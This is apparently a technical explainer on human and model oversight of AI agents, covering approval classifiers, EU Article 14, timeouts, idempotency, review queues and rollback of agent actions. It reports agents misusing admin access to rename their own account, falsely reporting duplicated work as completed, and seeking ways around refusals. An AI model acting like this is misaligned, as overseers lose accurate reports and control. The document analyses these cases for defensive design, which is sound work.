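The gap may exist only because users choose manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions offer more chances for serious harm. Suppose that, in both modes, serious harm occurred in 12% of flagged sessions that touched production and in none of the others. Anthropic's figures would then result if 52.5% of the flagged manual sessions and 20% of the flagged auto mode sessions touched production.

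Allow rules may also contribute, because manual approval leaves broad ones in force and some of the harmful actions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt. If a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged, the auto mode group would also include many sessions in which nothing bad happened, which would lower its percentage. Selection could also work in the opposite direction, since people who choose manual approval may be more careful than average. The comparison gives no sign that auto mode made real sessions more dangerous, but it can't show that auto mode made them safer.

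### Should the better reviewer replace the person?

If a model catches more dangerous actions than a human reviewer and costs less, the reviewer seems to add only delay. This argument is sound for routine commands, since Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of a set of commands, while the company's paid testers refused 13.6% of the same set.

For expensive actions, the argument should be about how much a person adds after the model has reviewed the action, not which of them does better alone. In the tester experiment, people refused six commands that the classifier allowed, or 0.57% of the total. Take an action with a 1-in-500 chance of losing $500,000. The classifier would cut the expected loss from $1,000 to $110, and a person who added 0.57% would save another $5.70, slightly more than the $5 it costs to ask. At this size of loss, even people clicking through prompts would roughly cover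 their cost, while an engineer who studied the request and caught half of what the classifier missed would save $55.

That engineer may also know something that the model hasn't been told, for example that the finance team still needs the old totals for an audit. Most of the AmPermBench errors came from unstated rules of this kind. A team should put such knowledge into the agent's instructions, but people rarely know in advance which fact will matter. A request to drop `total` may remind the engineer of the audit in time.

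Models may also share blind spots. In Qwen Code, the same model proposed and reviewed the actions. Choosing a reviewer from another company may not solve this. When Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions from the original requests, the miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated authorised from unauthorised actions still missed 29% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones. Most of these errors came from missing information, and a person without that information would have failed too, so they are weak evidence of flaws specific to models.

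Compaction is a clearer way for the agent and its reviewer to fail together. Auto mode's classifier enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the session each time. Anthropic warns that a limit can disappear if compaction removes the message. The agent and its reviewer could then both lose the same instruction. Summer Yue's agent apparently lost an instruction this way while working on her inbox. The user would still remember the instruction, and a deny rule stored outside the conversation would remain in place.

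Accountability is a weaker reason for keeping individual approvals than it first appears. The Gusto engineer told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." A company can't pass that responsibility to a classifier, but someone can answer for a workflow by setting its limits, choosing which actions run without review and reading the logs. Making a person approve hundreds of commands gives them the blame without much control. Accountability still requires a named person to decide which actions may skip human review.

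Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and the tester results did not change its advice. The classifier's default rules block production migrations unless the user has specifically asked for them.

For the migration agent, the team can use "ask" rules to enforce its two approval requests. Anthropic designed these rules to take effect before the classifier, so the classifier can't approve a matching action on its own. The classifier can then check actions the team didn't plan for, such as a new command the agent tries after batch 250 fails. An "ask" rule matches the text of a command, so it could miss a column drop inside a script, which is another reason to limit what the agent's credential allows.

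### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They should also stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions specifically.

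The article imposes no general duty to approve every action. It does require at least two competent people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Because the article refers to "natural persons", a model probably can't provide the required oversight alone, though it could be one of the measures. The oversight must also be effective, so a person who approves hundreds of prompts without reading them might not satisfy the requirement.

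The requirement covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The requirement was originally due to apply to those uses from 2 August 2026, but a July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed it to 2 December 2027, the date in the amended *Article 113*. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to an annotated edition of *Article 14*.

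An agent that changes a shop's orders table would probably fall outside both groups. If the shop used an agent to reject job applicants, Article 14 would probably apply to that agent from December 2027.

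## Timeouts, deadlines and unanswered requests

Review by a person or a model only works if an answer arrives. The engineer on call may be asleep, and a database or mail service can stop replying. Without a time limit, a workflow may hang for days. If it times out and retries without checking whether the first attempt succeeded, it may perform the same action twice.

### Six limits

A timeout limits how long one step may wait for a result, while a deadline limits how long the whole task may take. A heartbeat is a short signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A lease is permission to work on something, and it lapses unless the holder keeps renewing it. A budget caps the number of steps or the money a task may use. Approval expiry is the time after which an unanswered request lapses, so that a late approval has no effect.

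| Limit | Possible setting for the migration agent | Problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 5 minutes per batch | The database never replies |
| Deadline | 14 hours to fill the column | Many small delays add up |
| Heartbeat | Every 30 seconds | The machine running the harness crashes |
| Lease | 3 minutes, renewed with each heartbeat | Two copies of the agent work on the same table |
| Budget | 450 attempts at a batch, $100 of model use | The agent repeats itself |
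| Approval expiry | 2 hours for dropping the old column | Someone approves an outdated request |

A timeout can't replace a deadline. If each of the 400 batches took just under five minutes, none would time out, but the job would last 33 hours instead of ten.

A harness can mistake a running agent for a crashed one and start a second copy. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) compares two ways to keep the copies from interfering with each other, lock files and leases. A lock file is simple, but it remains if its owner crashes, and another program must then decide whether to remove it. A lease expires on its own, but the harness must check it before every write.

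Several limits can apply to the same wait, and the earliest one ends it. When a model provider was overloaded, Joshi's own harness displayed a stopping time five to six minutes later than the real one, because it reached its retry cap before its deadline.

### Choosing a timeout

If a timeout is too long, the caller ties up memory and connections while it waits for a reply that will never come. If it is too short, the caller abandons calls that were about to succeed, and retrying them adds load to a service that may already be slow.

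AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes how Amazon engineers usually choose a timeout. They decide what share of healthy calls they will accept abandoning by mistake, then set the timeout from the service's normal reply times. For a share of 0.1%, they set it at p99.9, the time within which 99.9% of replies arrive. If 999 of 1,000 replies take two seconds or less, the timeout is two seconds.

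A false timeout rate of 0.1% may be harmless for one step and troublesome for another. Over 400 batches, the chance of at least one false timeout is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%. That hardly matters, because rerunning a batch takes 90 seconds and writes the same values again. Over 12,000 emails, the same rate produces about 12 false timeouts, and each could result in a customer getting the same email twice.

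The method also needs a lot of data. A team that has timed only 400 batches can't say much about the slowest one in a thousand.

AWS warns that a p99.9 timeout works poorly when nearly all replies take the same time, because a slight slowdown then pushes many calls over the limit. The migration has this problem. If almost every batch takes between 85 and 95 seconds, a 95-second timeout would fail most batches as soon as the database slowed by 10%. AWS recommends adding some padding in such cases, and a five-minute timeout is acceptable here because no customer is waiting for a batch. For calls over the internet, engineers also have to allow for slow connections.

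It also matters what the timer covers. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds that worked well except just after new servers went into service. The timer included setting up a secure connection, which took longer than the timeout but happened only once per connection. The team fixed this by opening the connections before the servers received traffic.

Calls to the language model need their own timeouts, because a model that is reasoning silently looks the same as a dead connection. Joshi recommends one timeout for the first piece of output and another for the gaps between later pieces, with more time for slow models. Some harnesses treat about 30 seconds of silence as a failure, which suits only models that produce output steadily.

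### Why a timeout leaves the outcome unknown

After a timeout, the caller stops waiting, but the work may continue. Joshi's harness once reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command kept running and completed its side effect.

When a request over a network gets no reply, the caller often can't tell whether it was carried out. Suppose the migration agent asks the mail service to email a customer and hears nothing back. The request may have been lost, the service may have sent the email but its reply was lost, or the request may still be in a queue and the email will go out in a minute.

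If a request to send an email goes unanswered, a workflow can check the list of sent emails and try again only if the message is missing, but this can create a duplicate if the original request is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in 25,930 runs with nine models, using simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar jobs. In most runs, the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when the service had done the work and only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way. In those duplicated runs, they typically checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the original arrived.

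Better checking can't solve this, as Li proves by comparing two situations. The original request never takes effect in the first, and takes effect after a long delay in the second. Until it does, every check gives the same result in both. An agent that always finishes the task in the first situation must at some point send the request again. Since it can't tell the situations apart, it will also resend the request in the second, and the request will take effect twice.

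If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can avoid this by waiting that long before checking. When every delayed request in Li's test took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes got 99% of runs right. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited up to an hour got 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Checking the result of a request can be worse than not checking if the check misses recent changes. Agents duplicated 13% of actions when they had no way to look up the result and usually asked a person instead. They duplicated about 30% when they could look it up, because they trusted a result that did not yet include the delayed request.

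### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key lets a caller resend a request until it gets an answer, without knowing whether an earlier attempt succeeded. The key is a unique label that the caller attaches to the request, such as `column-notice/customer-4182`. The service stores the label with the result. If a request with the same label arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. This also prevents duplication when the original request is delayed and arrives after a retry, because both carry the same label.

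In Li's simulation, offering idempotency keys on every action that needed one reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% with no other change. Li chose which faults to inject, so 28% is not the rate in ordinary work, but the size of the reduction is good evidence for keys. Sending the emails needs a key, but filling a batch doesn't, because recomputing `total_cents` from `total` is already idempotent.

A team can't rely on the agent to report duplicates. In 90% of the runs where an agent duplicated something, it reported the task as completed. The migration team should compare the mail service's own count with the list of 12,000 customers.

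Services also delete keys after a time. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, examines payment programs that reprocess recent orders after a crash. A key has to last longer than the longest possible gap between the first and last attempts, but the numbers that determine this gap are scattered across settings files and operating notes. In one example, the notes allow for 45 minutes of downtime and mention a weekend alert that nobody answered for 40 minutes. The program then needs about as long again to work through the backlog, so two attempts at the same payment could be an hour and a half apart. The payment provider keeps keys for 24 hours, which is more than long enough.

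Keeping idempotency keys for 24 hours would not be enough if the workflow had to wait for a person over a weekend. Suppose an email request times out at 5 p.m. on Friday, and someone approves a second attempt at 9 a.m. on Monday. The service would treat that attempt as new because 64 hours have passed. Short tests seldom reveal such faults. In the payment programs that Sharma generated, testers who simulated a five-minute outage would find only 15% of the faults, and they would need to simulate a 12-hour outage to find them all.

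### When a model rewrites the request

An ordinary program resends exactly the same request, but an agent may rewrite it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that the new version may not match the original key. For example, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the action type, the content and the current time period. If the first email begins "Dear Ms Ortiz" and the second "Hello Ms Ortiz", the keys differ and she gets both. She also gets both if an identical retry falls into the next time period.

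Pan and Hou compute the key from selected fields instead. If these are the name of the mailing and the customer's number, changing the email's wording doesn't change the key. Choosing too few fields can give different emails the same key. If the key contained only the customer's number, the service would drop an unrelated email to the same customer later that day, and the agent would receive the first email's success message.

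Li's results suggest that agents omit keys more often than they change them. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key caused one, as did both retries for which the agent had generated a new key. The harness can prevent both mistakes by creating one key for each intended effect before the first attempt and attaching it to every attempt, whatever the model writes.

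### Retries that multiply

Retries work well when failures are rare and brief, but they make things worse when a service is failing because it is overloaded. AWS gives the example of a customer's request that passes through five layers of software and ends in a database query. If the database begins to fail and each layer tries three times, the top layer's three tries become nine at the next layer, and so on, until the database receives 3^5 = 243 queries instead of one. If each layer made three retries after its first try, the total would be 4^5 = 1,024.

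Agent harnesses can do the same on a smaller scale. Joshi's harness made three tries in each of six rounds, sending 18 requests to an overloaded provider, while the screen never showed more than "try 2 of 10". The agent may add another layer of retries by calling a failed tool again. The software library that makes the call may add one too, since many libraries retry without reporting it to the program that uses them. In Li's test, these hidden retries cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated the action before the model could check anything.

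AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises teams to retry at one layer only, to cap the number of tries or the total time, and to check first that the call is idempotent. It also warns against retrying errors that only a person can fix, such as missing permissions. The rejected credential at batch 250 is such an error, so the agent should stop and ask. A single delayed retry might be worthwhile if someone had replaced the credential seconds earlier, because such changes can take a moment to reach every server.

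Backoff means waiting longer after each failure, usually twice as long as before. Joshi's harness starts at half a second and stops doubling at about 32 seconds, so its first seven waits total about a minute. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait. If 20 agents lose their connection to the database at the same moment and each waits exactly eight seconds, all 20 retry together, whereas random waits of up to eight seconds would spread the retries out to two or three per second.

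A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. AWS has reservations about this popular design because it makes the system behave in two different ways, which is hard to test, and because it can considerably delay recovery. AWS prefers to limit retries with a token bucket. Each retry uses a token, and once the tokens are gone, retries continue at a fixed slow rate.

Those reservations come from running services that have to stay available. The migration can stop for an hour without hurting anyone, so slow recovery matters little. A breaker that halts it after five failed batches in a row would be sensible.

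### The agent that waited 81 turns

All these precautions deal with calls that fail, but an agent can also wait in vain when every call has succeeded. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague.

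For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had copied nothing, and its account still had the wrong name.

A timeout on the chat tool would not have helped, because the tool had sent the message successfully. A heartbeat would have looked healthy throughout. A smaller budget would have ended the run sooner, but it would not have prompted the agent to question whether it had asked Alex. It would have been more useful to stop the agent after, say, five turns without new information and make it check who had received the message.

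Checking what went wrong matters as much as stopping the agent. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model analyse 95 other failed runs. It judged that rules for stopping stalled agents could have applied to 40% of them, though this figure is rough because nobody reran the tasks with such rules. Some of the systems already detected loops, but their agents typically changed the next step without correcting the mistaken belief behind it, so the loop came back in another form. An agent may do the same after a timeout if the harness only prompts it to try again.

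*AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for teams of agents, records the original question, the expected respondent and what the reply must contain for each wait. Before the wait begins, the system checks that the recipient can answer without needing the asking agent's work. If the time runs out, the question goes to the agent's superior. In the simulated company, a harness with such a record could have compared the expected respondent with the actual recipient and found the mistake before the first turn of waiting.

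The model also didn't need to run 81 times to establish that no message had arrived. A harness can suspend the agent and wake it when a reply comes or the time runs out. In Pan and Hou's system, the agent can do other work while an approval is pending, which is useful as long as that work doesn't depend on the answer. For example, the migration agent shouldn't email customers about the change while it waits for permission to drop the old column.

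### The person as a slow dependency

A workflow depends on its reviewers as it does on its database, but reviewers are much slower. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 33.2 seconds with the screen that led to the fewest unsafe approvals. If 20 agents each ask for approval six times an hour, reviewing those 120 requests at that pace takes 3,984 seconds, which is more than the 3,600 in an hour. A single reviewer who never takes a break falls behind by about 12 requests an hour and ends an eight-hour day with more than 90 unanswered.

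Long waits begin before the reviewer reaches full capacity. *SARC* (2026) applies standard queueing theory to approval requests. Suppose requests arrive at random, at an average of λ an hour, and one reviewer can handle μ an hour. The reviewer is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time, and the average wait before a review begins is ρ/(μ − λ) hours. At 33.2 seconds a decision, μ is about 108. The table applies this formula, and its equivalent for two reviewers, to agents that each send six requests an hour.

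| Agents | Reviewers | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 55% | 41 seconds |
| 15 | 1 | 83% | 2.7 minutes |
| 18 | 1 | 99.6% | 2.3 hours |
| 20 | 1 | 111% | Keeps growing |
| 20 | 2 | 55% each | 15 seconds |

The 2.3 hours is a long-run average that would take many days to build up. In other respects the table is optimistic. It uses the median decision time as the average, although a few slow decisions usually pull the average higher. It also assumes that requests arrive independently. If one outage makes all 20 agents ask at once, the last request waits more than ten minutes.

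*SARC* calls an escalation too slow when the wait is longer than the time in which someone can still easily undo the action. If a mail service holds outgoing messages for ten minutes so that a reviewer can cancel them, one reviewer could usually keep up with 15 agents but not with 18.

In the same experiment, people who saw only a short description decided in about half the time but approved more than twice as many unsafe actions. At that speed, 20 agents would occupy a reviewer for 54% of the hour. Reviewers may also choose to check less. According to the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer with scarce attention does best by checking fewer outputs and putting less effort even into fairly risky ones. A short queue therefore doesn't prove that review is working.

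*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting and the number of approvals per hour. When the load is too high, the company can pause its less important agents or add reviewers. Letting agents take routine actions without asking is usually cheaper. If each of the 20 agents asked three times an hour instead of six, one reviewer would be busy 55% of the time.

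### When nobody answers

Joshi could observe how five other harnesses handle an unanswered approval request, and four of them wait indefinitely. Waiting avoids answering on the person's behalf, but it may leave the workflow stalled all weekend. The alternative is to set an expiry time and decide in advance whether the harness will then refuse the action, escalate the request to someone else, or proceed.

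Proceeding after a timeout treats silence as approval. With 20 agents and one reviewer, about one request in ten would go through because nobody had time to review it, and an attacker who could make the agents ask more often could increase that share. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) therefore never lets an expired request authorise an action. The system may refuse the request, escalate it or leave it unresolved. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) applies a safe default set by policy.

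When a request times out, the harness should tell the agent that nobody answered, not that someone refused. Joshi found that an agent may look for a way around a refusal if the message doesn't say who refused or that nobody was there. The agent also shouldn't repeat an expired request straight away, because retries add to the reviewer's load. For overnight jobs that nobody is watching, Joshi recommends immediately refusing any action that needs approval.

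Suppose the migration starts at 7:45 p.m. Batch 250 fails at about 2 a.m., and the agent asks for a working credential. If the request expires unanswered, the agent stops. The old column still holds every value and customers can still place orders, so stopping only delays the migration. Once someone replaces the credential at 9 a.m., the remaining 151 batches take just under four hours. Waking an engineer would save seven hours, but nobody needs the migration done sooner, and the decision would fall to someone half asleep. Proceeding would mean using the administrator's password, which the user never authorised. Treating the expired request as a refusal and sending a new one in the morning is clearly best here.

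The answer changes when the problem gets worse with time. Suppose another agent looks after the database server. At 2 a.m. the disk is 85% full and filling by five percentage points an hour, so it will be full at 5 a.m. and the shop will stop taking orders. The agent asks permission to delete old log files. An outage costs $10,000 an hour and the staff arrive at 8 a.m., so refusing costs $30,000. If there is a 2% chance that someone still needs the files, and losing them would cost $500,000, deleting them without approval has an expected cost of $10,000. Proceeding therefore looks better than refusing.

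Escalating is better still, because there are three hours to find someone. The harness can phone three people in turn and give each 15 minutes to respond. If each responds four times out of five, all three will fail to respond less than 1% of the time, so the expected outage cost is about $240. The real figure would be higher, because a fault in the phone system would affect all three calls and the alert in Sharma's example went unanswered for 40 minutes.

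The team can approve a smaller step in advance, such as enlarging the disk by a tenth for $50, for the harness to take on nights when nobody responds. This doesn't treat silence as approval, because a person has already considered the action and limited its cost.

The fallback also determines when the request should expire. If enlarging the disk takes ten minutes, the harness must stop waiting by 4:50 a.m. An expiry time of 4 a.m. would leave time to retry if the first attempt failed.

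## Undoing what a workflow has done

When a mistake gets past every reviewer and time limit, someone has to deal with its effects. Suppose an engineer discovers after 100 batches that the migration agent has been converting order totals incorrectly. The database stores `total` as a floating-point number, which can only approximate most decimal fractions. The agent multiplies this number by 100 and drops the fraction, so an order for $19.99 gets 1,998 cents in `total_cents` instead of 1,999.

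The engineer could respond in four ways:

| Method | What the engineer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore saved state | Replaces the database with last night's copy | The wrong values disappear, and so does every order placed since |
| Apply an inverse action | Drops `total_cents` | Only the agent's work disappears |
| Compensate | Pays a cent to each customer whose refund was a cent short | The customers have the right amount, but the records show two payments |
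| Repair forward | Corrects the formula and runs the 100 batches again | The new column is right, and nothing returns to an earlier state |

Restoring saved state requires the least understanding of what went wrong, but it discards good changes along with bad ones. An inverse action removes one effect and leaves everything else alone, although some inverses work only while a certain condition holds. Kang and colleagues put these conditional inverses on a separate level between exact inverses and compensation. They also lower a compensation's score according to its cost, such as a cancellation fee.

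Repairing forward is the best choice here because the old column still holds the right values and 100 batches take two and a half hours. If a program has already used the wrong values to pay refunds, the engineer also needs to run compensating actions for those refunds.

### The saga

A database can group changes into a transaction, which it applies completely or not at all. In principle the agent could make all its database changes in one transaction, and a failure would undo them all. But the database would keep every row the agent changed locked until the transaction ended. A customer who wanted to change an order from the first batch might have to wait ten hours.

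In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called a saga. The designer splits a long transaction into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and writes a compensation for each, C₁ to Cₙ. (In a saga, the word also covers exact inverses.) The workflow runs the steps in order. If step j + 1 fails, the database discards whatever that step had begun, and the workflow compensates for the completed steps, starting with the latest:

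T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The sequence of undo steps matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If a workflow creates a customer record and then an order for that customer, it must cancel the order before deleting the record. A saga avoids long locks, but other programs can see and use the results of early steps before the whole workflow has succeeded.

The migration would look like this as a saga:

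| Step | Compensation | Does it restore the earlier state? |
|---|---|---|
| Add `total_cents` | Drop it | Yes |
| Fill a batch | Empty `total_cents` in those rows | Yes |
| Drop `total` | Add it again and copy the old values back | Only from a copy made beforehand |
| Email 12,000 customers | Send a correction | No |

When batch 250 fails because of a rejected credential, the saga would empty batches 249 to 1 and then drop the new column. If emptying a batch takes as long as filling it, this would take more than six hours, even though dropping the column alone would delete the same values. Undoing is also the wrong response, because a rejected credential is not evidence of whether the first 249 batches are correct. Once someone replaces the credential, the agent can continue from batch 250.

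The compensations might not run at all. They change the same database, which would reject the agent's credential for them too. The harness needs a separate credential for running them, which the agent can't use and which doesn't expire at the same time as the agent's.

The saga can't undo dropping the old column, because adding `total` again produces an empty column. The agent can't recompute the old values from the faulty new column either, because $19.98 and $19.99 both became 1,998 cents. The harness has to save the old values before the step runs. Even then, orders placed after the company's programs switched to `total_cents` never had a value in `total`, so the team would have to calculate one.

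If the mail service fails after 5,000 emails, a saga that follows its rules mechanically would send 5,000 corrections, restore the old column and empty all 400 batches. It would be far better to wait and send the other 7,000. The migration therefore needs a point of no return, which is when the agent drops the old column. Before then, the harness can respond to a serious failure by undoing the work. Afterward, it should fix the problem and continue unless a person decides otherwise.

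Teams should test compensations as carefully as the steps they undo. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a design for networks of agents in companies in which each plan, including its compensations, is tested in an isolated environment before it runs. For the migration, a test could fill randomly chosen rows, run the compensation and compare every column with its earlier value. If a faulty compensation also cleared the customer's address, the comparison would reveal it before the compensation ran in production.

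Agents choose their steps as they go, so the step that failed may have no prewritten compensation. WSO2, a software company, sells a recovery layer that logs every action. After a failure, it retries, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs compensations in reverse order. It gets these compensations from a configuration file, information from the tool's maker, or a language model. The model is the weakest source for production work because it generates compensations on the spot, when the system is already in an unexpected state.

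### Restoring the agent's memory

Agent frameworks can save the conversation and the task's progress, and later return the agent to that point. This is useful after a crash, but it doesn't undo anything outside the framework. Suppose the framework saves the agent's progress just before the agent emails customer 4,182. The mail service sends the email, but the agent's machine crashes before recording the result. After the restore, the agent has no record of the email and sends it again.

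*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 test with simulated services in which all 10 restored runs repeated an action the agent had already carried out, while none of 10 unrestored runs did. None of the 12 agent frameworks and coding tools it examined guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. An idempotency key prevents repeated actions only if the harness keeps the key outside the memory it restores.

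The opposite mismatch occurs when a team reverses an agent's changes but leaves its memory alone. If an engineer puts the old column back without telling the agent, it may go on to email customers about a change that no longer exists. The harness should give the agent a record of what was restored and to what point. Erasing the failed attempt from the agent's memory would be simpler, but the agent might then repeat the mistake.

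To avoid duplicates, Zheng and colleagues propose logging every effect that leaves the system, at the point where the harness runs tool calls. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the agent is repeating an earlier request in different words, the harness returns the recorded result without running the call. If the request has a different purpose, such as a payment to someone else, the harness blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues did not build or test this remedy. A necessary email could go unsent because of a false match, or a duplicate could be sent because of a missed one.

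The harness can log the mailing and the customer's number, so the migration doesn't need a model for this. The harness should write one entry before each email and another after the mail service confirms it. If an entry has no confirmation, the harness can resend the email with its original key.

### Holding effects back

The other way to avoid unwanted effects is to delay them until the whole run has passed its checks. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents. File changes go into a private copy of the workspace, so the agent sees them when it reads a file but nobody else does. Messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox for release.

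Cordon also tracks which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the engineers' chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. At the end of the run, Cordon can trace the message back to the logs. If the run passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages; otherwise, it discards both.

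The developers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect. Without protection, all 45 effects went through. Cordon stopped all of them, while versions of existing defences stopped 14, noticed five too late and missed 26. This is good evidence that checking a whole run can catch problems that single-step checks miss, but weaker evidence about ordinary work, because the developers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon was designed to catch. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents completed about as many with Cordon as without it.

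Holding effects back also gives a reviewer better information. In another test case, an agent runs a clean-up command inside a folder it is allowed to change. The command looks routine, but the private copy shows that it would delete an unusually large number of files, so Cordon cancels it. Somebody has to choose a threshold for this rule that doesn't also block legitimate clean-ups.

The method suits the migration agent's mailing because no later step depends on it. The harness can put all 12,000 emails in the outbox, check that each customer appears once, and give a person the list to approve. The method doesn't suit an action whose result the agent needs, such as asking a supplier a question. Cordon's private copy covers files but not a live table that customers keep changing.

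Cordon can't undo an effect after releasing it. If it crashes while releasing messages, it resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it records that the outcome is uncertain and leaves it for someone to resolve. The definition of a transaction for agents in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) has a similar limit. Effects should become visible only after the checks pass, and after a failure the system should roll back or compensate for all "recoverable" effects, which excludes a sent email.

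### Undoing failed repairs

STRATUS is a team of agents that tries to repair cloud systems, which run programs across many machines. It works under a rule that a repair may not leave the system worse than before. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, define the severity of a failure as

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service promises + w₃ × unhealthy machines

where the team chooses the weights. A service promise might be that 99.9% of requests succeed. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

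STRATUS records the current state, runs a repair of at most 20 commands, and then measures severity again. It keeps the repair if severity is the same or lower, and otherwise undoes the commands in reverse order. In one example, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 while programs restart, then reduces it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty version of a program raises severity to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change, which returns severity to 15.

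The guarantee requires that only one agent change the system at a time and that the undo restore the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore refuses any action it cannot undo. It can make some actions reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Ordinary code performs the undo without calling a model.

Much of this relies on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on many machines. Kubernetes keeps a description of what should be running and adjusts the system to match, so restoring an earlier description undoes many changes. It doesn't bring back orders that a program deleted in the meantime. The severity score might not reflect that loss either, because missing orders may not trigger an alert.

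"No worse than before" also applies only after a repair has finished or the system has undone it. While the faulty version runs, customers experience severity 30. The limit of 20 commands keeps this period short, but a single command can take down a service.

The developers ran STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 problems in AIOpsLab, while the best other agent solved 6. In ITBench it solved 9 of 18 (50%), while the comparison agent solved 9.2%. The ITBench result deserves less weight because in eight problems STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failed programs, which happened to remove the simulated fault. Chen, Pan and colleagues warn that this may not work on real systems.

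A further test on AIOpsLab measured the contribution of undo:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Undo made the agent more capable as well as safer. Retrying was almost useless when each attempt started from the damage left by the last one. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and GPT-4o is now an old model that would make more failed attempts than a current one. Still, the gap between three and nine is large, and the explanation is plausible.

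### Restoring files and outside services together

An agent often changes its own files and an outside service in the same task. If the migration agent updates the orders table and writes a progress report, restoring only the report leaves it inconsistent with the table. To avoid this, *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores saved copies of the agent's files and running programs, and compensates for changes to outside services.

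To save a state, Planarian waits for current tool calls to finish and pauses the agent's isolated environment. It then copies whatever has changed since the last save and records its position in a log of external calls. To return to that state, it runs the compensations for all calls logged after that save, in reverse order, and restores the local files and programs. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt and receives a description of the restored state.

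The prototype creates compensations automatically for database commands. Planarian copies the rows a command will change before it runs, then records which rows it affected. Both steps happen in the same transaction as the command, so the change can't be saved without the undo information. Planarian can then restore changed or deleted rows and remove added ones. It blocks any call that it can't make reversible, which would include the customer emails.

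Planarian added 1% to 3% to the time agents took on system and database tasks, which is low enough to make frequent saving practical. This is more relevant to production than its result in a Mario video game, where an agent scored 15 times higher when it could return to an earlier point and try again. In production, customers may remember a failed attempt even after the workflow has been rolled back.

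Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data it may have to restore, which isn't true of the orders table. Suppose the agent fills a batch of rows at 3 p.m., a customer corrects the delivery address in one of them at 3:10, and the harness rolls the batch back at 3:20. If the undo restores the whole row as it was at 3 p.m., the correction is lost and the parcel goes to the old address. An undo that only emptied `total_cents` would keep the corrected address.

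*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores only the agent's memory and project folder, but it lets the agent decide when to go back. Both are saved before each decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The harness then restores the memory and folder from that point and adds the note.

AgentRewind was tested on 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each attempt, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. Agents that kept fixing their current work without going back completed 62.2% of assignments with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. AgentRewind completed more with both models. It also did better than restarting from scratch with notes or having a second model review each action. The comparison seems fair, because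 every assignment could be solved without going back.

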